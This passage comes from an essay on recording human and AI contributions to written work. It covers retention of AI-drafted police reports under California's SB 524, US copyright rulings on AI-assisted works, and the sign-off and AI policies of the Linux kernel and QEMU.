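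Keeping every draft would have shown the order in which an officer made changes and whether some came only after a supervisor's comments. If only the first draft is kept, all the changes appear at once.

The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which protects officers from having the model's words treated as their earlier testimony. If a suspect is running in the draft but walking in the report, the officer hasn't necessarily contradicted themselves. The draft can still show where a phrase in the report came from.

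The law's definitions leave gaps. The law covers systems that write a narrative from camera footage or an officer's dictation. Read literally, it doesn't cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a report. It also defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", although Draft One incorporates the officer's own notes into its drafts. A department could argue that such a draft doesn't meet the definition and needn't be kept. That reading would defeat the law's purpose, so a court would probably reject it. The section also sets no penalty and includes no guidance for judges on handling a report whose first draft is missing.

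Utah's earlier law, SB 180, requires less. According to EFF's summary, a report that contains AI-generated content must carry a disclaimer, and the officer must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California also requires the draft to be kept. A defence lawyer in Utah can learn that AI helped write a report and that an officer vouches for it, but can't find out which sentences the officer changed if the department hasn't kept the draft.

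Other jurisdictions' rules on AI-drafted police reports range from no specific requirements to a ban. SmarterArticles cites reporting from August 2026 that no Wyoming law specifically requires police to keep AI drafts or disclose the use of AI, although three departments there were testing AI drafting tools. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses any police narrative written with AI assistance.

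### What Axon now keeps

When California's governor signed the law, EFF noted that departments using Draft One would need Axon to change the product or would have to save the drafts themselves. In its guide, Axon announced a retention feature for December 2025. The feature is available only to law enforcement in the United States and is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. Unless a California department turns the feature on, Draft One would therefore not keep the drafts that the law requires the department to retain.

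The feature saves the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report, but none of the edited versions. This matches the final text of SB 524 fairly closely. Axon's definition leaves unclear which draft is saved if an officer discards one, adds details and generates another.

Another setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. SB 524 requires departments to keep the draft for as long as they keep the report, so a department that keeps reports longer than recordings would break the law by using this setting. Axon tells such departments to leave it off and keep drafts indefinitely.

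More seriously, Draft One doesn't store the officer's dictated and typed notes, and the audit trail shows only whether the officer provided any. Axon encourages officers to treat the notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only". Privacy may make them more candid, but they are the only record of what the officer wanted to say before seeing the draft.

Local policies have started to follow the law. A San Diego Police Department order (2025) bars members from using any AI program the department hasn't approved, and describes the disclosure as required on each page, which is stricter than the statute. Most of the problems reported in 2026 concern accuracy rather than compliance. In Lafayette, for instance, officers testing Form One, an Axon tool that fills in report forms, complained that it got names and number plates wrong. There don't seem to be any published decisions yet in which a court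 compared a retained draft with the final report.

### Comparing the first draft with the report

Suppose a California police officer stops a man outside a bar, uses Draft One to draft the report, and then edits it. Months later, the man's lawyer obtains both the original draft and the edited version.

| Statement | First draft | Final report | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He reached into his waistband." | Yes | Yes | Draft One produced the sentence and the officer left it in |
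| "His breath smelled of alcohol." | No | Yes | The sentence entered after the draft |
| "He said he was looking for his phone." | Yes | No | Someone removed the sentence |
| "He was aggressive." | Yes | "He was shouting." | Someone replaced a judgement with an observation |

The sentence about alcohol is the easiest to interpret. It almost certainly came from the officer, because a microphone can't pick up a smell and the sentence isn't in the draft. If it is false, the officer can't blame Draft One.

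The sentence about the phone helps the man, so his lawyer will want to know why the officer removed it. The officer may have noticed that the software misheard the man, or may have left out an inconvenient explanation. The recording could show which happened, and the lawyer can use the audit trail to identify which recording to request. Without the draft, the lawyer might not have known there was anything to look for.

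The sentence about the waistband matters most, but the comparison shows the least about where it came from. It has at least three possible origins. The officer may have said "he's reaching into his waistband" aloud at the scene or typed it into the notes afterwards, or the model may have inferred it from a shout of "keep your hands where I can see them". Models do make such unsupported inferences. A healthcare worker told a California hearing about a system that described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

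If the words are on the recording, they came from the officer. If they aren't, and the audit trail shows that the officer added notes but not what the notes said, nobody can tell whether the words are the officer's claim or the model's guess. The final text is the same in both cases, as with the two clerks who typed the same prompt. Storing the notes would let a reader tell the two apart.

Even where the model clearly invented the sentence, the officer signed a statement that the facts were true, so "the AI wrote that" is accurate but doesn't excuse the signature. Whether the officer lied or was careless depends on what they knew when they signed, which neither the draft nor the signed version can show. Timestamps in the audit trail might help in an extreme case, such as an officer who signed a 600-word draft after thirty seconds.

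Retained drafts may be more useful in bulk. A department with a few thousand pairs of drafts and final reports could see which errors officers usually correct and whether some officers never change anything. It would still need to check a sample against the recordings, because an unchanged draft may have been right.

### Copyright in the human part

The Copyright Office looks for a human contribution for a different reason. Copyright gives authors exclusive rights, so the office needs to know which parts of a work have a human author. Courts held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system can't be the author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

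Most of the difficult cases involve work that a person and a model made together. For *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office collected more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether copyright covers AI output. Nearly all the commenters on that question agreed that purely AI-generated material has no protection, but they disagreed about mixed work. The report concludes that existing law can handle mixed work case by case, and it treats three kinds of human contribution differently.

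Prompts alone don't make the user the output's author, because with current technology they don't give the user enough control over its expressive elements. This follows from the basic rule that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The lamp shop's clerk who typed "an apology, refund in ten days, keep it friendly" supplied every idea in the message, but under this test the clerk still didn't author the model's sentences.

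Human material that remains perceptible in the output keeps its copyright protection. If someone writes a page and asks a model to smooth it, they still hold the copyright in whatever original expression of theirs survives.

People can also have a copyright in the way they creatively select or arrange AI-generated material, and in creative changes they make to it. The copyright covers only those contributions, not the AI-generated material itself.

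Suppose the shop's owner wants a booklet on the history of lamps. If she asks a model to write it and prints the result, she probably has no copyright in the text, however detailed her request. If she writes it herself and has a model fix the grammar, she probably has copyright in nearly all of it. If she picks thirty captions from several hundred that a model wrote and arranges them into a story, she may have copyright in the selection and order, but a competitor could reuse any single caption.

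These tests give no weight to ideas and only some weight to decisions, so they are a poor guide to who thought of something. The owner in the first case might have worked out the booklet's whole argument before she wrote her request.

### A comic book in two parts

Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, explains that the Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its images, which came from an AI system. Someone else could therefore reuse a picture from the book, but couldn't reprint the book as a whole.

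The division was fairly easy because the pictures and captions were separate objects. Prose that a person and a model revised in turn has no such clear boundaries. In the lamp shop's returns policy, 13 of the 14 words count as the model's, and the clerk's only fresh change was a number, which hardly counts as authorship. But the model's version also kept several words from the clerk's draft. To claim only the human part of a long text like that, an applicant would have to rely on a record of its revisions or on memory.

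### Six hundred prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* tests whether enough prompting can amount to authorship. Jason Allen made the image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that he refined it through more than 600 prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register the image, and Allen sued.

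Allen argues that this much work easily meets the standard of originality, and that using Midjourney is no different from using a camera. He relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, the 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright. A camera also produces the image mechanically, but courts still treat the photographer as the author.

In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office asked the court to rule in its favour. According to the summary in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Office argues that Allen is trying to claim creative expression that Midjourney produced.

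The camera comparison gives Allen only limited support. A photographer who places the sitter and the lights decides much of how the picture will look, while someone who types a description leaves most of that open, and the same words can produce many different pictures. But photographers also take hundreds of frames and keep one that came out well partly by luck, and they are still considered the authors of their pictures.

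The number of prompts doesn't show whether a person intended the resulting image. One person could use 600 prompts to push the software towards a definite picture they had in mind, while another could type 600 loosely related requests and stop at an image they liked. Both spent the same effort, but only the first had a prior intent that the image matches. The wording and order of the prompts would be better evidence than the count. In the Copyright Office's view, even the first person may have supplied only a very precise idea.

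Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending in the federal court in Colorado on 28 May 2026, and the court seems not to have ruled since.

### One person signs for the whole patch

Many open-source projects settled a similar question long before language models. Contributors to the Linux kernel add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each patch, or proposed set of changes. They use this line to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they created the work "in whole or in part" and have the right to submit it, or that they are passing on work that others have made available on suitable terms.

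The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* builds on this by barring AI agents from adding the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Patches made with AI help should also name the agent and model version in an "Assisted-by" line.

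It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a meeting of the kernel's maintainers in late 2025. They agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to document the consensus but not to enforce it. The document came out with Linux 7.0.

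A sign-off needs no breakdown of the patch because it covers the patch as a whole. Maintainers want to know whether the project may use the code and whom to contact if something is wrong with it. In the lamp shop's refund check, the AI share of the 17 lines ranged from 0% to 118% depending on the counting rule, but under the kernel's rule the developer would be responsible for all 17 lines whichever figure was right. The "Assisted-by" line adds information about the tool, but it also applies to the whole patch. Anyone who wants to know about particular lines would still need a record such as those from Agent Trace or Git AI.

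### QEMU's doubt about the certificate

The QEMU project, which develops an open-source program that emulates computer hardware, uses the same certificate but came to the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 it decided to decline any contribution known to include AI-generated code. According to its documentation, the legal status of such code was too uncertain for a contributor to make a credible claim about its origin.

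A developer can read AI-generated code line by line, understand it and fix its mistakes, and still not know whether the model reproduced it from a program with an incompatible licence. The Linux kernel's rule makes the person who signs off on the code responsible for that risk. QEMU's developers doubted that anyone could honestly accept it, an objection that has little to do with how much of the code a person wrote.

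But a ban requires the project to work out which patches contain AI-generated code, a problem the sign-off avoids. Contributors can leave out the label, and software can't reliably detect AI-generated code in unlabeled patches. The ban depends mostly on contributors being honest, and the project loses useful work from those who are.

In September 2025, Bonzini (2025), in *docs/code-provenance*, proposed stating that contributors who sign off on a patch under an exception to QEMU's AI ban still take responsibility for the entire patch, "including any parts that were generated or assisted by AI tools". In May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed relaxing the ban because better tools had made it harder to justify. Bonzini also stressed that the certificate concerns the legal right to contribute code, not "creative expression". Copyright registration differs because it depends on authorship,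 and a person can have the right to submit a sentence or a function without being its author.

Under that proposal, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*, contributors would add a line stating what they used AI for, such as code, tests or documentation, but wouldn't have to name the model or include their prompts. A reviewer might find this more useful than the kernel's label because it indicates which parts need a closer look. The kernel's label would be more useful if a particular model turned out to make a particular mistake.

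### What each rule costs when the record is poor

The three methods depend on records to very different degrees.

| Method | What it settles | If nobody kept a record of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the machine's draft | Which words the person changed | The comparison is impossible |
| Claim only the human part | Which parts have a human author | The claim rests on the applicant's word |
| One person signs for everything | Who has to answer | The signature works as before |

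The signature takes the least effort and is the most robust of these, but it doesn't help the signer find errors. In the experiment with hidden defects, most participants whose final code was still wrong had been confident in it, so they could have signed for it sincerely. If a project or employer sends people more code than they can review, requiring their signature can turn them into the moral crumple zone described in the previous section.

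A signature also doesn't help anyone fix the cause of a mistake. If the lamp shop made each clerk sign for every message, the manager dealing with forty unauthorised refund promises would know which clerks to speak to, but would still need the first drafts to see whether the tool had proposed the refunds.

SB 524 requires both an officer's signature and a retained AI draft. The signature makes the officer responsible for the whole report and protects the accused by giving them someone to cross-examine. The draft can show whether the department has a problem with the officer or with the software, and it protects an honest officer by providing some evidence that an error came from the software.

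A rule can also assign full responsibility to someone other than the person at the keyboard. The ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot is as simple to apply as a sign-off requirement, but it places liability on the organisation that chose the tool and can change it.
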